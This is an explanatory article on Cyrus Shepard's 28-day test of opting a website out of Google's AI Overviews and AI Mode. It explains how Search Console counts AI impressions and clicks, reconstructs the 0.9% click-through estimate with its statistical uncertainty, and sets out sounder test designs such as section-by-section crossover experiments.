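# The opt-out study that estimated a 0.9% click-through rate from Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode

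## Google's AI search features, how clicks are counted, and what the opt-out does

In autumn 2026 the search consultant Cyrus Shepard took one website out of Google's AI search features for 28 days. From the change in the site's total clicks, Shepard estimated that about 0.9% of its appearances in those features had led to a visit. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search*, Shepard (2026) gave 0.7% to 1.1% as a reasonable range and warned readers not to assume that other sites would see the same result.

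The estimate covers links to websites in Google's AI-written answers. At the time, Google told site owners how often these links appeared but not how often people clicked them. Schwartz (2026) reported the result on 30 October in *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate*, called the study very limited, and added that nobody else seemed to have produced similar data.

### What a user sees

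An AI Overview is an AI-generated summary on Google's ordinary results page, with links to some of its sources. Google shows one when its systems determine that a generated answer would be especially helpful, such as when someone wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. The page still includes the ordinary results, meaning the unpaid links outside the AI features. Often, only the start of the summary is visible until the user selects "Show more". Users can't turn AI Overviews off, but after searching they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links.

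AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search. It shows an AI answer with links in place of the usual list of results, and users can ask follow-up questions. People reach it from a button on Google's search page or in its app, or by typing a follow-up question under an AI Overview. To write an answer, Google splits the question into subtopics and searches for them simultaneously, a technique it calls "query fan-out". Google says in its guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, that this brings up a wider set of links than a classic search would. Google also says that AI Mode may show a set of web links instead of an AI answer when Google has too little confidence in the answer.

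Google said that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over one billion in its 3 June 2026 announcement, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

The links appear in several places. Some are inside the answer, next to the sentence or bullet point they support, and desktop users can hover over them to see a small preview of the site. Others are at the end, as suggestions for further reading. Budaraju (2026) announced these placements for Google in May, in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. Sources can also appear as cards beside an AI Overview. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) described how these cards change when a user clicks a link icon in the text, and may be different when the same search is repeated a minute later.

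Google kept changing this layout around the time of Shepard's test. On 31 August, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) reported that some AI Overviews on desktop now opened at full length, with a question box that leads into AI Mode. On 15 October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources. *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that by 11 November every search for a definition brought up a fully opened AI Overview. A click-through rate describes the layout in which it was measured, so a figure from September or October 2026 may already be a little out of date.

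### Impressions, clicks and click-through rate

Site owners track their traffic from Google in Search Console, a free tool, mainly through its Performance report. Google's *What are impressions, position, and clicks?* defines the report's basic terms.

An impression is one showing of a link to a website, and a click is when a user follows that link out of Google. The click-through rate, or CTR, is clicks divided by impressions. If Google shows a link 1,000 times and users click it 9 times, the CTR is 0.9%. AI impressions and AI clicks are those for links inside an AI Overview or an AI Mode answer, and the AI CTR is AI clicks divided by AI impressions.

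Google counts impressions differently for ordinary results and links in AI Overviews. An ordinary result gets an impression as soon as the user loads the page of results it is on, even if the user never scrolls down to it. A link in an AI Overview must first scroll or expand into view. John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, applied the same principle to the AI figures in June 2026, saying that if the user must activate something to see a link, Google counts the impression only once the user has done so. Search Engine Journal reported his reply in *Google's Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted*. Because the count depends on a link, an AI answer can also name a site without giving it an impression.

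Some of the gap between an AI CTR and the CTR of ordinary results can come from how impressions are counted. An ordinary link near the bottom of the page gets impressions from people who never saw it, which lowers its CTR, while links hidden in an unopened AI Overview get none. Google's move to fully opened AI Overviews could lower the AI CTR even if people click just as often, because links that used to be behind "Show more" can now gain impressions without any action by the user.

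In AI Mode, Google treats each follow-up question as a new search, so a site linked in two answers in the same conversation gets two impressions.

A site can appear in the AI Overview and again in the ordinary results below it. Shepard published a screenshot of a results page with three links to the same site in the AI answer and one in the ordinary results. Practitioners were unsure whether a double appearance counted as one impression or two. Google counts one impression when the same page of a site appears in both places. Mueller confirmed this in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *Google's sneaky trick with duplicate links*.

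When the two links lead to different pages of the site, the number of impressions counted depends on which part of Search Console's Performance report the owner reads. The chart at the top counts by "property", Search Console's name for a site, or a section of one, that an owner has registered, so two appearances in one set of results make a single impression. The table of individual pages counts each page separately. Google's *Performance report (Search results)* explains both methods. The separate report on AI features, which Google launched in June 2026, also counts by property in its chart.

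| Where the site's links appear | Main report, chart | Main report, table of pages | AI report, chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same page in the AI Overview and below it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One page in the AI Overview, a different one below it | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One page, behind a "Show more" that the user never opens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same page in an AI Mode answer and in the answer to a follow-up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
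| One page in the ordinary results only | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Together, the first and last rows imply that if a site loses its place in the AI Overview for one search but keeps its ordinary result, its AI impressions fall by one and its total impressions stay the same. Subtracting AI impressions from total impressions therefore undercounts the site's impressions in ordinary results by the number of searches in which it appeared in both places.

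The chart also counts clicks by site, while the table of pages counts them by page. If someone clicks a link, returns to the results and clicks it again, both show one click. If the second link leads to another page of the same site, the table shows two clicks and the chart shows one.

Average position, a third measure in the report, can also mislead. Position is the rank of a link on the results page, where 1 is the top. An AI Overview takes up one position, which all the links in it share. Google records only the highest position a site holds in each search. If a site has a link in an AI Overview at position 1 and an ordinary result at position 4, Google records 1. Without the AI link, it would record 4, even though the ordinary result had not moved.

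### What site owners could see from June 2026

Google has long included data from its AI features in the main Performance report. It added AI Mode to the totals on 17 June 2025, according to PPC Land, and had told Search Engine Roundtable that site owners would not be able to separate it out. AI Overviews and AI Mode both fall under the search type "Web", together with the ordinary results.

On 3 June 2026 Google introduced a Search Console report covering only AI features, at first for a limited set of websites. It showed AI impressions, which site owners could break down by page, country, device and date (Google, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026), but not clicks or search terms. The same impressions continued to count in the main report.

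An owner therefore had one half of the fraction. The AI CTR needs AI clicks on top and AI impressions below. Search Console gave the lower number, and for the upper one it gave only a sum:

total clicks = AI clicks + clicks on ordinary results

If a site had 60 clicks in a month and 1,000 AI impressions, its AI CTR could have been anywhere from 0% (if none of the clicks came from AI answers) to 6% (if all of them did). Nothing in Search Console could narrow that range until 1 December 2026, when Google began to show AI clicks and CTR, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026).

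The opt-out gave site owners an indirect way to estimate how many clicks came from the AI features. A site that opts out gets no AI clicks, so its remaining clicks must come from ordinary results. The difference between its total clicks with and without the AI features is an estimate of its AI clicks, provided that nothing else changed in the meantime.

### The opt-out

The control originated in British competition law. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, gave Google "strategic market status" in general search. This status lets the CMA impose specific rules on a firm with substantial and entrenched market power. In January 2026 the CMA proposed a rule to protect web publishers, mainly because it was concerned that they had too little choice over how Google's AI used pages collected for ordinary search. In March Google said it was developing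 a specific opt-out, and on 3 June the CMA imposed the rule, explaining its reasons in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features in search, and to give them "clear and detailed metrics" on how users engage with that content there. Google may not penalise a site for opting out, for example by moving it down in the ordinary results. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, six months after the notice and two days after Google began to show AI clicks. Google must also provide control over individual pages by March 2027.

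On the day of the CMA's decision, Google announced a test of the opt-out with a limited group of UK site owners. In early July the setting began appearing in accounts outside the UK, including some in the United States, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). On 31 August Google said the opt-out and the AI report were available to all websites worldwide. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* noted that some owners might still not see a report, for example because their sites had too few AI impressions.

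Before the new setting, site owners could already limit or remove a page's snippet, the short extract under a search result. A page without a snippet cannot serve as a supporting link in an AI answer, but its listing in the ordinary results is also barer. The new setting lets owners opt out of the AI features without changing their ordinary listings. Shepard slightly overstates the earlier restriction by writing that owners had to block Google's crawlers, and so disappear from Google Search, to stay out of the AI features.

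According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, when an owner excludes a site, links to it disappear from AI Overviews and AI Mode, and from AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google also stops using the site's pages for "grounding", which means supplying an AI answer with material from the web. AI answers still appear, drawing on other sites, and Google warns that they may resemble the excluded site's content. Shepard told Schwartz that AI Overviews appeared before, during and after the test, and that only the site's place in them changed. An opt-out test can therefore measure the traffic a site gets from links in AI answers, but not what would happen if Google showed no AI answers.

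Google says it removes content within one or two days of the setting taking effect, and that some may remain longer because of stored copies. Shepard's site disappeared within an hour.

The setting applies to a property, which can be a whole domain, a subdomain such as a blog, or all addresses that begin the same way, such as those in a single directory. Unless its owner chooses a setting, a property inherits one from the closest property above it that was set by hand. If none was, it follows the domain's default, which is to be included. For example, excluding a whole domain also excludes the directories /business/ and /business/cats/. If the owner then sets /business/ back to "include", /business/cats/ is included again too, because it now inherits from /business/.

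Inheritance depends on the exact form of the address. Google doesn't treat a property for the "www" version of a site as the parent of the version without "www", and the same applies to the secure (https) and non-secure (http) versions. An owner who wants to opt out the entire site should change the setting on the domain property and check that no section below it has its own setting. An owner can also exclude one directory and leave the rest of the site in.

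Google says it does not use the opt-out setting as a ranking signal elsewhere in Search. Even if the order of the ordinary results stays the same, clicks on them can change, because users see a page where the site no longer appears in the AI answer.

Google can still use an excluded site's content to train its models, including those that write the answers in Search, unless the owner also uses a separate control, Google-Extended. Google may also keep using the site's text to help its search systems understand the language of queries and web pages. To keep a page out of Google Search altogether, an owner still needs the older "noindex" instruction.

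## What the study did and what it reported

Shepard tested the opt-out on his own website. He is a former head of SEO at the software company Moz. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of making websites more visible in search results. He now runs a consultancy, Zyppy, and writes a newsletter, Zyppy Signal. He had risked his own traffic before, in an experiment where he "disavowed" every link to his website, which means he asked Google to ignore the links from other sites.

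In the newsletter article about the opt-out, Shepard identifies the site only as "our website", which could mean the consultancy's site, the newsletter or something else, so it is hard to know what its visitors were searching for. The site was small, and the published figures imply that it got 5,000 to 10,000 impressions and 20 to 40 clicks a day in Google Search.

### The 28 days

Neither the newsletter article nor Schwartz's earlier report gives the dates of the test in its text, but Shepard presents the test as a response to the worldwide release of the opt-out, which Google announced on 31 August 2026. The site was back in AI answers when Schwartz reported the result on 30 October, so the 28 days must have begun by 2 October. Google announced clearer links in its AI answers on 15 October, so the layout may have changed between the periods Shepard compared.

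Shepard wanted to know how much visibility the site would lose, whether anyone was clicking its links in AI answers, and how much traffic it could lose by opting out.

Before the test, the site had 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day. Within an hour of the opt-out, it stopped appearing in AI answers, and its AI impressions fell to zero. Shepard published a screenshot of a search after the opt-out, in which the site still ranks first in the ordinary results but its three links in the AI answer are gone.

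The AI Overviews themselves stayed on the results pages throughout, so users could still find what they needed there without visiting any site.

After 28 days Shepard opted back in. The AI impressions returned almost as fast as they had gone.

### The results

Shepard published the results first in a LinkedIn post and then in the newsletter on 5 November. The newsletter article has more of the numbers.

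| Measure | LinkedIn post, as Schwartz reported it | Newsletter article |
|---|---|---|
| AI CTR | about 0.9% | about 0.9%, with a range of 0.7% to 1.1% |
| CTR of the whole site in Google Search | – | about 0.4% |
| AI impressions as a share of all impressions | about 8% | about 10% |
| Clicks on ordinary results | fell during the opt-out | CTR about 2.3% higher with the site in AI answers |
| Share of all clicks that came from AI features | – | about 21%, or 23% with the halo effect |

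The AI impressions are Google's own counts. The AI CTR, the halo effect and the shares of clicks are all estimates.

Shepard describes the calculation in two ways. He told Schwartz that he had looked at the site's overall CTR and impressions and subtracted the known AI impressions. In the newsletter, he writes that the estimate came from "some statistical analysis" of total clicks with and without the AI features. Neither description is detailed enough for someone else to repeat it. Shepard calls 0.7% to 1.1% a "reasonable range" without saying how he arrived at it, so it should not be read as a confidence interval.

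On a site this small, the percentages represent very few visits. An AI CTR of 0.9% on 500 to 1,000 impressions a day is between 5 and 9 daily clicks.

When the site's links stopped appearing in AI answers, clicks on its ordinary results also fell, especially for the pages that had appeared in those answers most. Shepard had not expected this halo effect. The 2.3% is a relative change, not 2.3 percentage points, which would be impossible on a site with an overall CTR of 0.4%. With the AI links, the ordinary results brought about 1,023 clicks for every 1,000 they would have brought without them.

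Shepard suggests that users who see a site several times on one page are more likely to trust it and click at least one of its links, but adds that nobody knows the cause for sure. The test could not show the cause because it recorded only how many people clicked. The change may also be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic.

### Why Shepard presented 0.9% as high

A rate of 0.9% means that more than 99 out of 100 appearances in an AI answer brought no visit. Shepard accepts that this sounds very small, but compares it with the 0.4% for the whole site. By that standard a link in an AI answer did more than twice as well as the site's average appearance in Google. (Further down, the same article says "nearly 2x". The rounded figures give 2.25.)

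AI impressions were about a tenth of the total but brought about a fifth of the clicks, because their click-through rate was more than double the overall rate. Out of every 10,000 impressions, about 1,000 were AI impressions, and at 0.9% these brought 9 clicks. All 10,000, at 0.4%, brought 40. Nine out of 40 is 22.5%, close to the 21% that Shepard reports, and rounding could account for the difference. Adding about 2 points to the 21% for the halo effect gives the 23%.

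So 0.9% is high only relative to a low average. It would be disappointing for a site with better ordinary results and an overall CTR of, for example, 3%. Part of the gap between the two rates may also come from differences in how Google counts impressions for ordinary results and AI links.

Schwartz's site shows the same pattern as Shepard's. After Google began publishing AI clicks in December, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* that his site had an AI CTR of 0.7%, compared with 0.4% overall.

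### Where the two accounts differ

Shepard does not explain why AI impressions went from about 8% of the total in the LinkedIn post to about 10% in the newsletter. The two figures may cover different days, or one may be rounded more loosely. The difference affects the most striking result. With the same click-through rates, an 8% share would mean that AI features brought 18% of the site's clicks, not 22.5%.

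Shepard also wrote in the LinkedIn post that the average position across the whole site "actually increased", which he attributed to a couple of new posts and to brand searches, meaning searches for the name of a company or site. He presumably meant that the average moved closer to the top, since a site usually ranks first for its own name. New posts and brand searches can both bring clicks unrelated to the opt-out, so the opt-out was not the only change during the test. If the tested site included the newsletter, Zyppy Signal, its archive also shows new posts, with three about Google rankings in September and another on 20 October.

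On the pages with the most AI visibility, average position worsened during the opt-out and improved again afterwards. Losing a link in an AI Overview can by itself worsen the position Google records, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Google moved the pages' ordinary results down.

### Shepard's caveats and commercial interest

Shepard warns twice in the newsletter that the numbers come from one experiment on one site. He writes that visibility in AI answers "varies wildly across publishers" and asks readers to treat the findings as a rough guide. The LinkedIn post had called the test an "admittedly small case study".

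Shepard also says that he had done a fair amount of work to get the site cited in AI answers, and that this may be why so many of its clicks came from them. This caveat affects the 21% more than the 0.9%. Such work should get a site into more AI answers, which raises its AI impressions and therefore the share of its clicks that come from AI features. It is less clear that the work makes users who see the link more likely to click it. A site that AI answers rarely cite could have the same AI CTR as Shepard's and still get only a few percent of its clicks from AI features.

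That work is also part of what Shepard sells. The consultancy Zyppy lists companies that invest in "AI search visibility" among its ideal clients. In May 2026 Shepard published a list of 23 factors associated with being cited by AI search engines, drawn from 54 experiments, patents and case studies (PPC Land, *23 factors that actually get your content cited by ai search engines*, 2026). A companion piece, *7-Step AI Citation Audit Checklist* (Shepard, 2026), is for paying subscribers only. The article about the opt-out promotes it directly below the estimate that AI features brought 23% of the site's clicks.

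Shepard is a consultant who helps companies get into AI answers, so he benefits from evidence that those answers send visitors. The newsletter's subtitle is "Google AI citations are significantly more important than we thought". His stake in the result is a reason to want the daily click counts and the formula, which would let someone without one redo the estimate. It doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, and he gave up some of his own traffic for four weeks to get them.

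### How the trade press received it

Two publications for search professionals covered the study, and both stated its limits clearly. Schwartz wrote that 0.9% was "not as bad as you'd expect" and suggested that nobody else had such data because other site owners were probably too afraid to opt out. He went further on the halo effect, telling readers that an opt-out would likely also affect their ordinary results, although one site is weak evidence for that.

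Southern (2026) led with the share of clicks instead of the CTR in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, published on 9 November, after the newsletter article. The headline presents the figure as an estimate for one site, and the summary below it describes the halo effect only as "a possible lift on regular listings".

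## Checking the calculation and running a sounder test

Shepard published the result of his calculation but not its steps. His other figures are detailed enough to reconstruct it roughly, and the reconstruction shows how much chance or an unrelated change in traffic could have changed the 0.9% estimate.

### The subtraction

Because Google includes AI clicks in a site's total, the drop in that total during an opt-out gives the estimate. For two periods of equal length, with nothing else changing:

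AI CTR = (total clicks while included − total clicks while excluded) / AI impressions while included

If the periods differ in length, daily averages work in the same way.

Shepard reports 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day. The table below covers 28 days at the bottom, middle and top of that range, using his reported rates of 0.9% and 0.4% and an AI share of 10% of all impressions. It is a reconstruction from rounded figures, so the site's real click counts may differ.

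| Over 28 days | 500 AI impressions a day | 750 a day | 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI impressions | 14,000 | 21,000 | 28,000 |
| AI clicks, at 0.9% | 126 | 189 | 252 |
| All impressions | 140,000 | 210,000 | 280,000 |
| All clicks while included, at 0.4% | 560 | 840 | 1,120 |
| Clicks left while excluded | 434 | 651 | 868 |
| AI share of clicks | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

In the middle column, the site gets 840 clicks in four weeks with its AI links and 651 in four weeks without them. The difference is 189, which is 0.9% of 21,000.

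If AI impressions were 8% of the total, as in the LinkedIn post, the same 189 AI clicks would be 18% of 1,050. The AI CTR would still be 0.9%, because the formula does not use the site's total impressions.

The calculation Shepard described to Schwartz was slightly different. One reading is that he took the CTR of the ordinary results during the opt-out, applied it to the non-AI impressions of the other weeks, and treated any clicks above that number as AI clicks. Unlike plain subtraction, this allows for a rise or fall in the number of searches. But subtracting the AI impressions from the total undercounts the ordinary ones whenever the site appears in both the AI and ordinary results.

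Suppose that happened in a fifth of the site's AI impressions, or 4,200 searches. The site would then have 193,200 impressions while excluded, and its 651 clicks would give a CTR of 0.337%. At that rate, the 189,000 impressions left after subtraction would produce 637 ordinary clicks instead of 651. The remaining 203 clicks would give an AI CTR of 0.97%, which is slightly too high.

Anyone repeating the test should also check how Search Console counts impressions. According to Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, the AI report's chart switches from counting by site to counting by page when the owner adds a page filter. An AI answer with links to three different pages of a site would then add three impressions instead of one. If every answer had three such links, an AI CTR of 0.9% would fall to 0.3% with no change in what users did. The report's days also run on Pacific Time,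 so a setting changed early in the morning in London takes effect near the end of the previous day in the data.

The sum should exclude AI Overviews in Discover, because Google reports them separately. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, points out that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the main Discover totals include the AI figures, and advises against adding or subtracting them.

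### How much of the difference could be chance

Even if nothing about a site or its audience changes, it won't get the same number of clicks in two consecutive months. If people click independently of each other, the standard deviation of a count, which is the usual measure of its random variation, is about the square root of the count. For 840 clicks that is 29, and for 651 it is about 26. The errors combine when one count is subtracted from the other:

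standard deviation of the difference = √(840 + 651) ≈ 39 clicks

A 95% range extends about two standard deviations either side, so the 189 AI clicks could be from 113 to 265. Dividing by 21,000 impressions gives an AI CTR of roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. The bottom of Shepard's range of daily impressions gives nearly the same result, and the top gives 0.6% to 1.2%.

Shepard's own range of 0.7% to 1.1% is narrower. With two 28-day periods, a range that narrow would include the true value only about seven times in ten. The AI share of clicks could also be anywhere between about 15% and 30% because of chance variation alone.

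A longer baseline would narrow the range by averaging the included traffic over more days. Schwartz quotes Shepard as saying that the 0.9% describes AI impressions "before and after" the opt-out, so Shepard may have used more than 28 included days. With 56 included days, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 1.2%. Further gains are small because a longer baseline can't reduce the random error in the 28 excluded days. Even an infinitely long baseline would leave a range of about 0.7% to 1.1%. Shepard's range is therefore possible as a 95% range, but only with many months of steady traffic for comparison.

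These errors are minimums because real clicks come in bursts. For example, a newsletter or forum may mention a page and lead many people to search for it on the same day. If bursts doubled the variance, the 95% range with two 28-day periods would be 0.4% to 1.4%.

The main finding rests on a difference of 189 clicks, which is almost five standard deviations from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain all of it. The claim that AI links did better than the site's average of 0.4% is less certain. It holds in the simple calculation, where the range starts at 0.5%, but is borderline if traffic is as uneven as in the second calculation.

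### The halo effect

Shepard reports a 2.3% higher CTR on ordinary results while the site was in AI answers. That is about 15 extra clicks in four weeks, on a base of 651 ordinary clicks. Even if he had been able to count ordinary clicks exactly in both periods, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of 36 clicks. On a site of this size, an effect would have to reach about 11% to be distinguishable from chance.

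He also couldn't count them while the site was in AI answers, because Search Console showed only total clicks. The opt-out therefore produced one number, the drop in total clicks, and that number has two unknown parts:

drop in total clicks = AI clicks + change in ordinary clicks

A drop of 189 could consist of 189 AI clicks and no halo, 174 AI clicks and a halo of 15 (an AI CTR of 0.83%), or 100 AI clicks and a halo of 89. The totals fit all three equally well. If Shepard attributed the whole drop to AI links, as the formula does, he assumed a halo of zero, and a figure of 2.3% must have come from a further step that he hasn't described.

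Opting out can also increase ordinary clicks, because some people who would have clicked a site's link in the AI answer may scroll down and click its ordinary result instead. Wilson-Beales makes this point about the AI clicks that Google now reports, calling them the traffic "exposed" by an opt-out, not the traffic a site would lose. In an opt-out test, people who switch reduce the drop in clicks, so subtraction misses their AI clicks. If 30 people in Shepard's test had switched and there was no halo, the true number of AI clicks would have been 219, and the AI CTR 1.04%. The test measures the net effect of being in AI answers on the site's clicks, which isn't quite a click-through rate but may be more useful to someone deciding whether to opt out.

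The way Google counts impressions could by itself produce a halo of about the right size. In the earlier example, a fifth of AI impressions came from searches in which the site also had an ordinary result. During the opt-out, the site got 651 ordinary clicks from 193,200 impressions. With the site in AI answers, subtracting AI impressions from the total leaves only 189,000, so the same 651 clicks give a 2.2% higher CTR even though nobody behaved differently. Whether this happened in the study depends on steps that Shepard hasn't published, but he can check it. He told Schwartz that overall impressions dropped during the opt-out. If search demand was steady and they dropped by less than the number of AI impressions lost, the difference is the number of searches in which the site appeared twice.

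Shepard's best evidence for the halo is that it was strongest on the pages with the most AI visibility. Comparing pages is useful because a change in season or in Google's rankings should also affect pages that AI answers rarely cite, while the loss of AI links should not. But the pages with the most AI visibility also lost the most AI clicks, so their totals would fall the most even without a halo. The counting problem would also be largest on those pages.

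A more informative comparison would divide the cited pages by whether they also rank in the ordinary results. A page that appears in AI answers but almost never in the results below them has few ordinary clicks to gain or lose, so its drop in clicks comes almost entirely from AI clicks. A page that usually appears in both places can lose AI clicks and any halo. If the second group loses more clicks per AI impression than the first, that would be evidence for a halo. If it loses fewer, people are switching to the ordinary link. The comparison is still imperfect, since pages that rank well may also get better links in the AI answer, and a user who sees one page in the answer may click another page of the same site below it. The owner should choose the groups using data from before the baseline, because pages picked for an unusually good month tend to do worse the next month anyway.

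The marketing agency Seer Interactive reports a much larger figure, a 35% higher organic CTR for brands cited in AI Overviews. Seer says that being cited "leads to" the extra clicks, but its study appears to compare brands that AI Overviews cite with brands that they don't. Well-known brands probably get more citations and more clicks, whether or not one causes the other. Shepard's approach is better suited to finding a cause because he removed the citations himself and watched what happened on the same site, but his site was too small to detect an effect of 2.3%.

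Google's publication of AI clicks in December 2026 removes one of the two unknowns. An owner who opts out now can subtract the reported AI clicks from the drop in total clicks to find the net change in ordinary clicks. A test still needs about 30,000 ordinary clicks in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3% halo. A site with 1,000 a day could reach that with a month opted in and a month opted out, while Shepard's site would need about three and a half years of each.

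### What else could have changed the clicks

The subtraction is very sensitive to unrelated changes in traffic because there are far fewer AI clicks than ordinary ones. If ordinary clicks in the reconstruction had risen by 10% during the opt-out for some other reason, the excluded total would be 716 instead of 651, and the estimated AI CTR would fall to 0.6%. A 10% decline would raise it to 1.2%. Either change would distort the estimate by about as much as all of the random error, and a website's traffic can easily change by 10% from one month to the next.

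Several such changes were possible in autumn 2026. August is a holiday month in much of the world, and many business topics get more searches in September. Shepard mentioned new posts and brand searches. Rankings were also changing. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, reported the worldwide release of the opt-out on 31 August. Four days earlier, the same outlet, Search Engine Land, had reported in a headline that Google's August spam update had hit rankings harder than normal. Anyone who opted out in early September and used August as the baseline would have had that update in the middle of the comparison. AI Overviews also began to appear on more searches in late September.

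| Change | Effect on the estimated AI CTR | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Season | Too low if demand rises during the opt-out, too high if it falls | A section of the site that stays in AI answers throughout, and repeated periods |
| New posts | Too low if they bring clicks during the opt-out | Count only pages that existed before the test, or publish nothing new |
| Brand searches | Too low if they rise during the opt-out | Track clicks on the brand name separately |
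| Ranking updates | Either direction | A section that stays in, and repeated periods |
| More AI Overviews | Too high if they take ordinary clicks during the opt-out | A section that stays in, and no comparison across the date of the change |

The main Performance report shows search terms, so a site owner can exclude clicks from people who searched for the site's name. The AI report had no search terms when Google introduced it, so the owner couldn't exclude the same searches from the AI impressions. It is safer to keep these brand searches in both counts and check whether the number of brand clicks changed.

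Shepard seems to have compared the opt-out period with the weeks before and after it, which corrects for a steady trend. If traffic grows by the same amount each week, the average of the weeks before and after equals the traffic expected during the opt-out if opting out had no effect. The comparison doesn't correct for a sudden change, such as a ranking update or a post that becomes popular for two weeks and then fades.

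Opting out may remove more than a news site's AI links. Wilson-Beales mentions reports, which Google hasn't confirmed, that a site could also lose its place in the Top Stories box of headlines when that box appears inside an AI Overview. Those headlines may get far more clicks than the small source links, and subtraction would count both kinds of clicks together.

### Testing one section against another

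The control also works on a subdomain or a folder, so an owner can opt out one section and leave the rest of the site in. The folder needs its own entry in Search Console, called a URL-prefix property. Google's *Add a website or platform property to Search Console* recommends creating these when an owner wants separate data for parts of a domain. With a separate property, the owner also doesn't need a page filter, which makes the AI report switch to counting by page.

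Before the test starts, the owner should check for folders that override the setting above them. Google added information about such overrides to the control page in early October (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*).

The simplest version of the test is to opt one section out and leave a similar one in. Suppose each section gets 420 clicks in the first four weeks. In the next four, the section that opted out gets 300 and the other gets 399, a decline of 5%. Without the opt-out, the first section would presumably also have declined by 5%, to 399. So the opt-out reduced its clicks by 99, not the 120 that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

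Professional testers use more elaborate forms of the same idea. SearchPilot's *Data-powered SEO testing* describes a model that forecasts the traffic of an unchanged group of pages and uses it to adjust the forecast for the changed group. The principle is standard, but the claims about the tests' accuracy come from SearchPilot, which sells them.

A comparison section reduces bias, but on a site as small as Shepard's it also makes the estimate much less precise. Only half of the AI impressions are in the test, and the counts for the other half add their own errors. With the reconstructed figures, the 95% range for the AI CTR becomes 0.2% to 1.6%, about twice as wide as before, so we learn very little from the estimate.

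Swapping the sections halfway through, which medical researchers call a crossover design, fixes most of this. Section A is included in AI answers for the first four weeks while section B is excluded, and then they switch. The table shows this design for Shepard's site split into equal halves, with all traffic growing by 10% in the second period for an unrelated reason.

| | First 28 days | Second 28 days, with 10% growth |
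|---|---|---|
| Section A | In: 420 clicks | Out: 358 clicks |
| Section B | Out: 326 clicks | In: 462 clicks |

The sections got 882 clicks while they were in AI answers and 684 while they were out, a difference of 198. They had 10,500 AI impressions in the first period and 11,550 in the second, so the estimate is 198 divided by 22,050, which is still 0.9%. A simple before-and-after test on the whole site would have given 0.6% with the same growth. The crossover takes 56 days, the same as a before-and-after test with 28 days in and 28 days out, and has about the same random error. It also keeps half of the site in AI answers at any time, so the owner never has to take the whole site out at once.

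The test works best when the sections have similar traffic and cover different topics. If both have pages about the same subject, Google might replace a link to one with a link to the other, and the section that stays in would gain AI clicks because of the test. Sections can also differ in ways that skew the result, for example if a ranking update hurts product reviews but not how-to guides. Choosing pages at random would deal with these differences, once Google offers the control for single pages.

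### Repeating the periods and fixing the plan

More switches make it less likely that a coincidence explains the result. A ranking update can fall in one excluded period by chance, but similar events are unlikely to fall in all four. Tossing a coin to set the order within each pair of periods helps keep the owner from choosing to opt out in weeks that look quiet. Each period should last a whole number of weeks, since many sites get far fewer clicks at weekends.

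The days just after each switch don't belong to either state, because Google may take a few days to remove all of a site's links. Leaving out the first week after every switch is cautious, and the AI impressions show whether a week was long enough.

An owner can work out beforehand how long the test must run. For a 95% range that extends a chosen margin either side of the estimate:

days in each state = 3.84 × (daily clicks while included + daily clicks while excluded) / (daily AI impressions × margin)²

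Shepard's site had about 750 AI impressions a day, and got about 30 clicks a day with AI links and 23 without. By the formula, a margin of 0.2 percentage points, which matches his range of 0.7% to 1.1%, requires 91 days opted in and 91 days opted out.

| Site | AI impressions a day | Days in each state for ±0.2 points | For ±0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard's, as reconstructed | 750 | 91 | 364 |
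| Ten times as large | 7,500 | 9 | 36 |
| Same ordinary traffic, a fifth of the AI impressions | 150 | about 2,040 | about 8,170 |

The last row assumes the same AI CTR of 0.9%. A site that AI answers seldom cite would need more than five years in each state to reach even the wider margin, because its few AI clicks are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in its traffic. The site's owner can learn the AI CTR from Google's counts but can't check it by opting out.

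Tests of smaller changes have the same limit. *Google AI Impressions Moved With No Clear Traffic Change In 10 Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports on SearchPilot experiments in which edits to web pages changed their AI impressions. Most of the edits had no clear effect on organic traffic, and Southern concluded that a test of traffic alone would miss their effect on impressions. If the AI CTR were low, traffic would show no clear change even if every AI click were real. On Shepard's site, an edit that raised AI impressions by 20% would add about 38 clicks in four weeks, which is one standard deviation.

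Before starting, the owner should write down the dates, the pages, the formula and the size of effect that would count as a halo. Otherwise they could easily try several baselines and keep the one with the most interesting result, even without meaning to mislead. Shepard says he didn't expect the halo effect, so it is a reasonable idea to test next on a larger site, but the data it came from can't also confirm it. Publishing the daily clicks and impressions with the result would let others try a different baseline.

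### Other opt-out tests

Nobody seems to have published a second opt-out test with click figures by early December. That is understandable, because although the test was the only way to get those figures until December, running it meant losing traffic. Since then, site owners have been able to see their AI clicks in Search Console without that loss.

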